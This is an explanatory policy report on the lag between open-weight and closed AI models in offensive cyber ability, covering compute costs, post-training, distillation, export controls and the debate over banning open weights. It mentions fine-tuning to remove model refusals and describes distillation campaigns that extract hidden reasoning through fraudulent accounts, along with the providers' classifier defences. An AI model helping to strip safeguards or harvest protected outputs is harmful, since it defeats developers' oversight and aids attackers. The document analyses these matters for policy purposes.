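Users with enough hardware still have to decide how much computing to use on each task. AISI estimated the cost of its simulated attacks in July 2026 from the developers' advertised prices. It also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models always solved.

| Model | One 100-million-token attack run | Average short task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
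| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

One run with Opus 4.5 cost as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek later raised its output prices, on 16 August, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Even if the whole cost of a DeepSeek run had risen by a factor of 4.6, it would still have been less than $6.

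Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a $50 run succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $500 on average. An $85 run that succeeds 65% of the time costs about $131 per success, so the model with the more expensive runs is cheaper overall. At $1.19 a run, even a 1% success rate would bring the cost per success down to $119. But a model that always stalls at the same step will never succeed, however many runs a user buys.

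Letting a model work for longer can help it complete tasks it would otherwise fail. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on hacking tasks. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. Because each further gain of the same size requires another doubling, progress eventually becomes expensive, but an attacker could afford several doublings at these prices.

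The effect is larger on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed its 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. On its separate hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A test that stops early can therefore make a model look much weaker than it would be for a user who lets it run longer.

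More computing helps most when the model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. On a health benchmark in the same study, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. This suggests that long runs will help less with laboratory advice, since the model can't see whether the experiment worked.

Longer runs also don't seem to help open models catch up. When AISI raised the limit on short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that raising the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six increased GLM-5.3's successes from 105 to 130, still far fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol managed in two hours.

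Spending more on an open model can still produce results that matter. According to Epoch AI, the Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built from published fixes cost roughly $1,000 for each of the six releases, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a spy agency.

### How a model improves after release

Better software around a model can also make it more capable without changing its weights. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks soon exceed that limit. AISI used a tool that compresses the earlier part of the work into a shorter record, so the model can continue without losing the earlier context. Anyone can add such a tool to an old open model, though AISI could not work out exactly how much of its results came from this software.

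Users of open models can run them in software designed for closed ones, so they are not limited to the tools a model's developer publishes. Z.ai, for example, ran many of its GLM-5.3 tests inside Anthropic's Claude Code.

Further training changes the weights and can have much larger effects. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes its gains to post-training, the later stages in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and complete tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

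| Test | What it involves | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Long command-line tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |

The scores rose most on tasks with many steps and least on academic questions. The base model evidently had more ability than GLM-5.2 could use. Post-training can therefore reduce the kind of weakness at long tasks that limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's tests.

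Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar history. Moonshot made it from Kimi K3 using much more computing power for post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from training. By the company's own figures, the published version solves 81% of the problems on a hard exploit-development test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this restriction. Someone with suitable data might recover some of that difference. The unrestricted version's score shows how much the model could have learned, but not how much it would cost an outsider to train it to that level.

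### What volunteers can add

Z.ai's success does not mean that volunteers could have made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2. The company says it used more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing. A training environment is a simulated workplace where the model attempts a task and a program checks the result. Building thousands of them, and keeping a large model working in them without errors, takes skilled engineers as well as money. Lambert stresses that Z.ai is exceptionally good at this, and says Chinese companies increasingly buy environments from specialist suppliers.

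Memory is another obstacle. While training a model in the ordinary way, a computer stores several extra numbers for each parameter, and a common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter in all. For GLM-5.2 that comes to

744 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 11.9 terabytes,

or about 149 cards of 80 GB, compared with five for running the compressed model. Users can avoid most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. This is often enough to remove refusals or teach a narrow subject, but it doesn't supply the tasks and computing behind a general improvement like GLM-5.3's.

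In early September, soon after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions of the model and only three fine-tuned ones. Compression lets more people run a model but doesn't make it more capable. More fine-tuned versions may have followed, and people can keep theirs private.

Communities have done some post-training on smaller models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that for *INTELLECT-2*, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because most of the machines only have to try tasks and send back the results, and they can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised set-up.

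AI agents may reduce the expertise people need to train models. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can improve another model by training it, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Even if an agent can plan the training, users still need hardware to run it.

### Training a model from scratch

If developers stopped publishing strong models, communities would have to train their own, and the first difficulty would be slow internet connections. Machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it, which they do over very fast links inside a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that over ordinary home connections, the simplest method would take about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters.

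Researchers have largely solved this by having the machines exchange less data. Each machine can work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its changes, and can then round the most important changes and send only those. The run in *Covenant-72B* (2026) compressed these messages by a factor of more than 146. These methods waste some computing, and the waste grows with the number of machines. Extrapolating roughly from small experiments, Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 machines might need six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same result.

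The amount of computing is a bigger problem. A standard approximation for the arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

*Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, spent 40 days training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. By comparison, GLM-5's base training used 27 trillion tokens (*GLM-5*, 2026), and a figure in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known at the time, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

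| Model | Trained by | Parameters per token | Tokens | Training FLOP | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Internet contributors | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet contributors | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 |
| GLM-5, base training only | Z.ai | 40 billion | 27 trillion | 6.5 × 10^24 | 77 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

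Covenant-72B used about 18 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B. About 20 contributors took part at a time, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so they were hardly hobbyists. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have enjoyed the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. A later project, Orion-100B, has begun training a model with 100 billion parameters on single data-centre cards spread around the world. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts its speed at about 65% of a data centre's, but this is the developer's own claim about an early run.

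The gap with Z.ai is much smaller than the gap with xAI. Covenant-72B used about a fourteenth of the computing that went into GLM-5's base training. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, three times what GLM-5 needed. If a network that large wasted as much computing as Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests, it would supply only about half of what GLM-5 needed. Producing a model like GLM-5.3 would also take data, expertise and a great deal of post-training.

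In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computing used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough machines to do so this decade, but expects them to produce larger models than they do now, still behind the frontier.

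A model that a community trains may not be open. In the Agora system, each machine holds only part of the model, so no participant ever has the complete weights. An extension of the method is meant to stop anyone from extracting them. The contributors could then decide together who may use the model, a form of control they would lose by publishing the weights.

For now, communities that want a model near the frontier have to start with one that a well-funded company has published. They can compress it, remove its refusals, connect it to better tools and let it work for longer. If companies stopped publishing models, people could still do all this with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they could not afford to replace the base models.

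## Who decides which weights become public?

Communities can improve a base model only after a company publishes it, and the companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index. Anthropic could have eliminated that gap between closed and open models the same day by publishing Fable 5.2's weights.

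This is the most serious objection to the claim that the models' ability, not control, limits what open-source communities can do. The limit on ability then results from a control that developers apply before release instead of during use.

The objection is weaker over longer periods. A company may pay for an expensive training run only because it expects to sell access to the model. If every company had to publish its models, open models would immediately match closed ones, but the next year's best model might be worse than it would otherwise have been. The objection also applies less directly to the companies behind the leading open models. Z.ai and Moonshot appear to publish their best models, so they would have to build better ones before releasing them.

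Government policy also affects which weights become public. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a twenty-fifth of the number used for xAI's Grok 4. With more chips, Chinese companies could probably train and publish stronger models.

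### What developers decided in 2026

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so its decision about Mythos concerned who could use the model through its service. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 under its Project Glasswing programme. The model's successor, Mythos 5, is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, according to Baptista and Chen. The public can buy Fable 5, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.

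The US government briefly made part of this decision for Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed the company to restrict access to newer models, including Fable 5. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, when Shenzhen's commerce bureau listed the withdrawal in its weekly trade bulletin.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks while it assessed the model's security and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release. Those warnings were probably the most lasting benefit of the delay, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever people later do with the model.

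Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced cyber ability. Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson do not report a reason from Alibaba.

Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate because the same decision often serves both.

| Developer | Decision | Safety reason | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited Mythos to selected organisations | Risk of attacks on software | Keeps a valuable model away from rivals |
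| Z.ai | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks | Security checks and stronger safeguards | Early access for launch partners, and publicity |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3.1 Pro with weaker cyber skills | Less help for attackers | Fewer problems with regulators |
| Alibaba | Withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen model | None reported | Customers have to pay for access |

A decision is better evidence of concern about safety if the developer gives something up by making it. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos, and Moonshot accepted lower scores on security tests. Z.ai lost little by waiting two weeks, and used the launch to present GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Mythos for small security teams and open-source developers. Alibaba may have been motivated by concern about misuse, the Chinese government's new export proposal or a wish to earn more from its best model. It has a growing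 reason to charge, since it said in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases help Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. A shortage of chips also makes it hard for them to serve many customers while training their next models, and people who download the weights run them on their own hardware. If a start-up gained more chips and more paying customers, both reasons would weaken, and it might stop publishing even if its view of the risks stayed the same.

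### Training on another model's answers

Keeping weights closed does not stop rivals from learning from a model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is a prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and P is the probability that the student would write that token next. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The developer needs the teacher's answers to calculate it, but not the teacher's weights.

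Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also produce.

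MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, by Anthropic's count, and concentrated on programming and tool use. Anthropic identified the company from technical details of the requests and found that their timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this account is right, a rival can start learning from a closed model almost as soon as the public can use it.

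The exchanges contained little text by the standards of pretraining. Even if each of the 16 million had contained 10,000 tokens, they would have totaled 160 billion, or about 0.6% of the 27 trillion tokens in GLM-5's base training. Distillation therefore can't replace the base model. But a much smaller amount of good material can matter in post-training, the stage that produced GLM-5.3's large gains on long tasks.

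### How providers try to stop it

Distillers want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer even more than the answer, because it shows the student model how to work through a problem. Anthropic's defences concentrate on this reasoning. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans, caps or charges people who keep trying.

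Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that these methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. With the same effort, a data set that once took a month to collect would take ten months to eight years. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue.

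Anthropic made these measurements itself, and it can't count extraction that it fails to detect. Anyone with an account can still get ordinary answers, and a distiller can move to another provider. OpenAI has taken similar steps. In its internal tests, automated attackers recovered GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards (OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*).

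Blocking dangerous requests to a teacher model is not enough to stop dangerous skills from spreading to a student model trained on its answers. OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that also help in an attack. The student does not inherit the teacher's filters or account checks.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

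Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks distillation can bring China's best models "within a few months" of America's, but not level with them or ahead. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, he argues that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and so lets Chinese companies partly evade the limits on chips. He doesn't estimate how long the lag would be without it, and his company has an obvious interest in the answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question raised by Anthropic's accusations.

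No one seems to have publicly measured that benefit in terms of months. A researcher would have to train the same base model twice, once with the collected answers and once without, and compare the results with those of closed models over time. The developers that Anthropic accuses could do this, but they have little reason to publish the results.

GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to tell from outside where a model's abilities come from. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing the model, and Z.ai had not responded when Reuters reported the accusation. Z.ai credits its own expanded post-training. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows how much any distillation or the post-training contributed.

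The new defences may provide some evidence of how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal, and the defences work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI claim, open models that begin post-training after October 2026 should fall further behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too early to test this, because Moonshot announced it only 12 days after Anthropic's post. A longer lag could also have other causes, such as a sudden jump in the ability of closed models.

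If distillation does help much, controls on closed models also affect people who never use those models. An account check that stops someone from distilling Claude today may leave others with a weaker open model to download several months later. This is another reason to think that controls on closed models make some difference overall.

### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open models come from China, so the Chinese government has more influence over what becomes public than any single company. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies whose export would be banned and 17 that would need a licence.

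China's proposed export bans cover AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents used in these settings, and models offered as services after training on what Chinese law calls "core data". AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence if it reached certain scores, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A developer that fears its general-purpose model might fall under the malicious-code ban has a reason to reduce the model's attack skills before publishing it.

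A separate clause deals with the core technology of large models. It covers the weights, key intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A model falls under this clause if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures when the company exports it.

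ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by 20 October. Many Chinese models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token, which keeps their training computing low. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so by the usual approximation it would reach the threshold only after

10^26 / (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 417 trillion tokens,

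about 15 times as many as its base training used.

More models meet the size threshold of 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk lists four, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is also large enough. GLM-5.2 is well below the threshold. A company could design a model to fall just under it, though the model might still qualify through its ranking.

The ranking condition is the vaguest. It refers to mainstream Chinese and foreign evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, among other things, but does not specify a leaderboard. A place in the top ten on one measure could be enough, so a heavily used model could qualify even if many others were more capable.

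Another clause requires a licence for models that are trained on "important data" and offered as services. China's cyberspace regulator defines this broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). Jincheng Tongda & Neal note two exceptions. One covers important data that is lawfully available to the public. The other applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer meets several other conditions, including preventing the model from reproducing that data.

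### How the draft treats open weights

The Commerce Ministry wants to keep open-source releases easy. In its questions and answers on the draft, which IT之家 reproduced in full, it says automatic licences would let companies export open-source AI technology essentially as soon as they file. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls.

| How a covered model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
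|---|---|
| People use weights that are already public | No control |
| The developer publishes new weights | Licence, granted automatically |
| Users reach the model through an API, app or website | No control |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| The developer installs it on another company's machines abroad | Licence |

The table covers models in the licence category. Akin says the automatic licences would apply only to restricted technologies, so they would not help a developer whose technology was on the banned list.

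The law firms warn that companies can't yet rely on these concessions. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post it was unclear how the fast process for open-source technology would work in practice. Colville also thought compliance work could delay or prevent Chinese companies' partnerships with foreign cloud providers. That would affect people who use large open models through a host.

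The exemption for published technology also gives developers a reason to release models above the thresholds before the rules become final, and ChinaTalk suggests that companies may rush to do so. This could speed up the spread of strong models for a few weeks, although the rules are meant to slow it.

The ministries have already put one part into effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way on that date. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, authorises foreign use of Chinese technology or passes control of the technology to a foreign owner, and the Commerce Ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing of model weights as an example of authorised foreign use. Companies have to judge for themselves whether the rule applies, and registration is not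 an application for a licence.

Registration has not stopped open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a Chinese state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the size threshold, but Moonshot still published it on 4 November, 19 days after the rule took effect.

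Public consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin said the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by then.

Misuse is only one of the government's concerns. ChinaTalk thinks the clause on large models is mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, and the clauses on cyberattacks mainly to protect state security. Webster argued in August that Beijing could already stop companies from publishing weights, so it must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thought a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests might change its mind. The October draft's treatment of attack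 tools fits that prediction, but its automatic licences leave ordinary open releases almost unrestricted. Officials could easily intervene later by ending automatic approval.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models than on developers of closed ones, unless the models are very capable. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence does not have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

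This exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The act covers models placed on the EU market wherever their developers are based. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the EU's threshold, though GLM-5's base training, at about 6.5 × 10^24, would not.

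The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. That power is much more useful before publication than after it.

### The American dispute over a ban

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, reports appeared that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration also considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

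Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reports 77 initial signatories, and a later version of the letter on Microsoft's website lists more than 200. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models. Google and OpenAI could sign without promising to publish their own best models.

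The signatories argue on economic grounds that organisations can build on open models without paying frontier prices for every task or depending on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their best security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and adapt. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the break-in on its systems is a good example. The signatories also say that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

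Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would mainly protect American AI companies from competition and would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter that they widen access and give customers more control.

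He proposed three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories also want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, as long as ordinary distillation stays legal. The two sides are therefore closer on a ban and on distillation than the public argument suggested.

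Amodei and the signatories disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. Amodei's strongest example is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The signatories' case is stronger in cybersecurity, since a company can use an open model to find a flaw and repair it within days. Their comparison with open-source software works less well in biology, where people can't fix a weakness by installing an update. Even in cybersecurity, attackers can use models such as GLM-5.3 against people who update late.

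Amodei wants testing to settle such questions case by case, and mentions research on new training methods that might make open models safer. However, laboratory trials in biology are too slow for most release schedules. He acknowledges that the testing would also have to be worldwide, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because an outbreak would threaten it too.

No American ban on open weights had followed by early November. On 4 November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

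### Why one willing developer is enough

A user needs only one good open model. If Aᵢ is the ability of developer i's best model, and rᵢ is 1 when that developer publishes it and 0 when it does not, the best ability available for download is

max(A₁r₁, A₂r₂, …, Aₙrₙ).

Suppose five developers have equally capable models and four keep theirs closed. The fifth can publish and give users everything the other four withheld.

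The chance that at least one developer publishes its weights rises quickly with the number of developers. If each of n developers independently has a probability q of withholding its weights, the chance of at least one release is 1 − q^n. If q is 90%, that chance is 41% with five developers and 88% with 20.

This can happen even if every developer wants to avoid harm. Each has to use imperfect tests to estimate the danger, and the one with the lowest estimate will be the first to publish. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It gets worse as more developers reach a given level of ability, because the lowest of many estimates is likely to be further below the truth than the lowest of a few.

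Real developers' decisions are correlated, so coordinated restraint is more feasible than the formula implies. A single order from Beijing could stop Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba from releasing weights. But users could still download models from other countries. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, Amazon's Ergo trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. By that measure, a complete halt to Chinese releases would have set open-source users back by about three months at most, and only if it had begun before the strongest Chinese weights were public.

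## Does the claim survive as the best models improve?

As long as one capable developer keeps publishing, users of open models eventually get most of what the best closed models could do some months earlier. Suppose a closed model first reaches a dangerous level of ability on date T, and open models lag behind by L. An open model then reaches that level on

T + L.

A steady lag delays the level but does not prevent it.

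Controls on closed models can therefore limit what people do with that ability only between T and T + L. By then, closed models will usually have new abilities, and controls on those still matter. As long as closed models stay ahead and their controls mostly work, the claim that such controls make no difference is false of the newest abilities, though it becomes true of each ability in time.

The claim that public models are too weak to do much damage will not hold for as long. It becomes false once an open model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and it stays false for as long as that level remains dangerous, because nobody can recall the released weights.

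### Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the model was a step up from earlier ones in attack tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. With a lag of four to seven months in cyber ability, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. The prediction was about right for browser exploits, since GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome's V8 engine. On a wider range of software, it had only about two thirds as many successes as Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which probably predate Mythos Preview.

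The gap in attacks on whole networks is harder to judge. Mythos was the first model to complete the attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks, SC Media reports, and no open model seems to have done that. But in the November test by Vals, a DeepSeek model came within eight percentage points of a restricted OpenAI model. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to The Geek, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek. However, Vals gave credit for partial progress, so its result is weak evidence that an open model can finish an attack.

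Open models could already match Mythos Preview on some tasks before it appeared. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an experiment by the security company AISLE, which gave eight models the piece of code where Mythos had found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, including gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published the previous August. But AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search by choosing the right code. Results varied on a second flaw, in OpenBSD. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole published attack, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code sound.

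Experts underestimated how soon open models would be able to build exploits. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media in July that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at that task. GLM-5.3, which can build exploits, was public within two months. One early model does not refute Anthropic's forecast that such models would take 6 to 12 months to become widespread, but anybody can download this one.

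The simple formula also depends on closed models improving steadily, but Mythos Preview was a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the general ability of Anthropic's best model rose by about eight index points in the two months before the announcement, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

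If open models had continued at the old pace, they would have had to make up the jump as well as the usual lag. With a jump of J months, the date becomes

T + L + J,

or between 7 March and 7 June 2027 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits more than six months before the start of that range. Z.ai therefore made a similar jump in this skill soon after Anthropic did, whether it found the methods itself or learned them from others.

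### Why leaders stay ahead while abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same progress can help both the leaders and everyone behind them. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computing to train it:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h gives how much computing the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that this computing produces. Both improve over time because chips become cheaper and training methods become more efficient.

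Training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost about $5. The same budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect), so a company that can spend a billion dollars stays ahead of one that can spend a million, even though both improve.

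The rates that Pilz and colleagues cite show how quickly a lead in any one ability can disappear. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months. Computing per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed level each year by a factor of

2^(12/9 + 12/24) ≈ 3.6.

At that rate, a level of performance that costs $1 billion to reach today would cost about $22 million in three years and less than $2 million in five. Costs may fall at a different rate for language models, but the effect would be of the same kind.

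Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then spread. They identify two things that can weaken the leaders' advantage. On some tasks, better models eventually become hardly more useful, as seems to have happened with abusive images. A leader can also publish its weights, which spares everyone else the cost of training. Such releases are the main reason ordinary users lag by only months. A hobbyist who had to wait until they could afford to train a Mythos-level model would wait many years.

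### Time to prepare

If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, society can still use the time before it does. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards.

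Toner objects that such a policy aims at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner make smallpox. Governments may be able to watch the few companies at the frontier, which need enormous computing clusters. But the cost of reaching a fixed level keeps falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly argues that controls on nuclear weapons were very costly but somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

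The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be before any model has it. If that date is F, the buffer lasts for

T + L − F.

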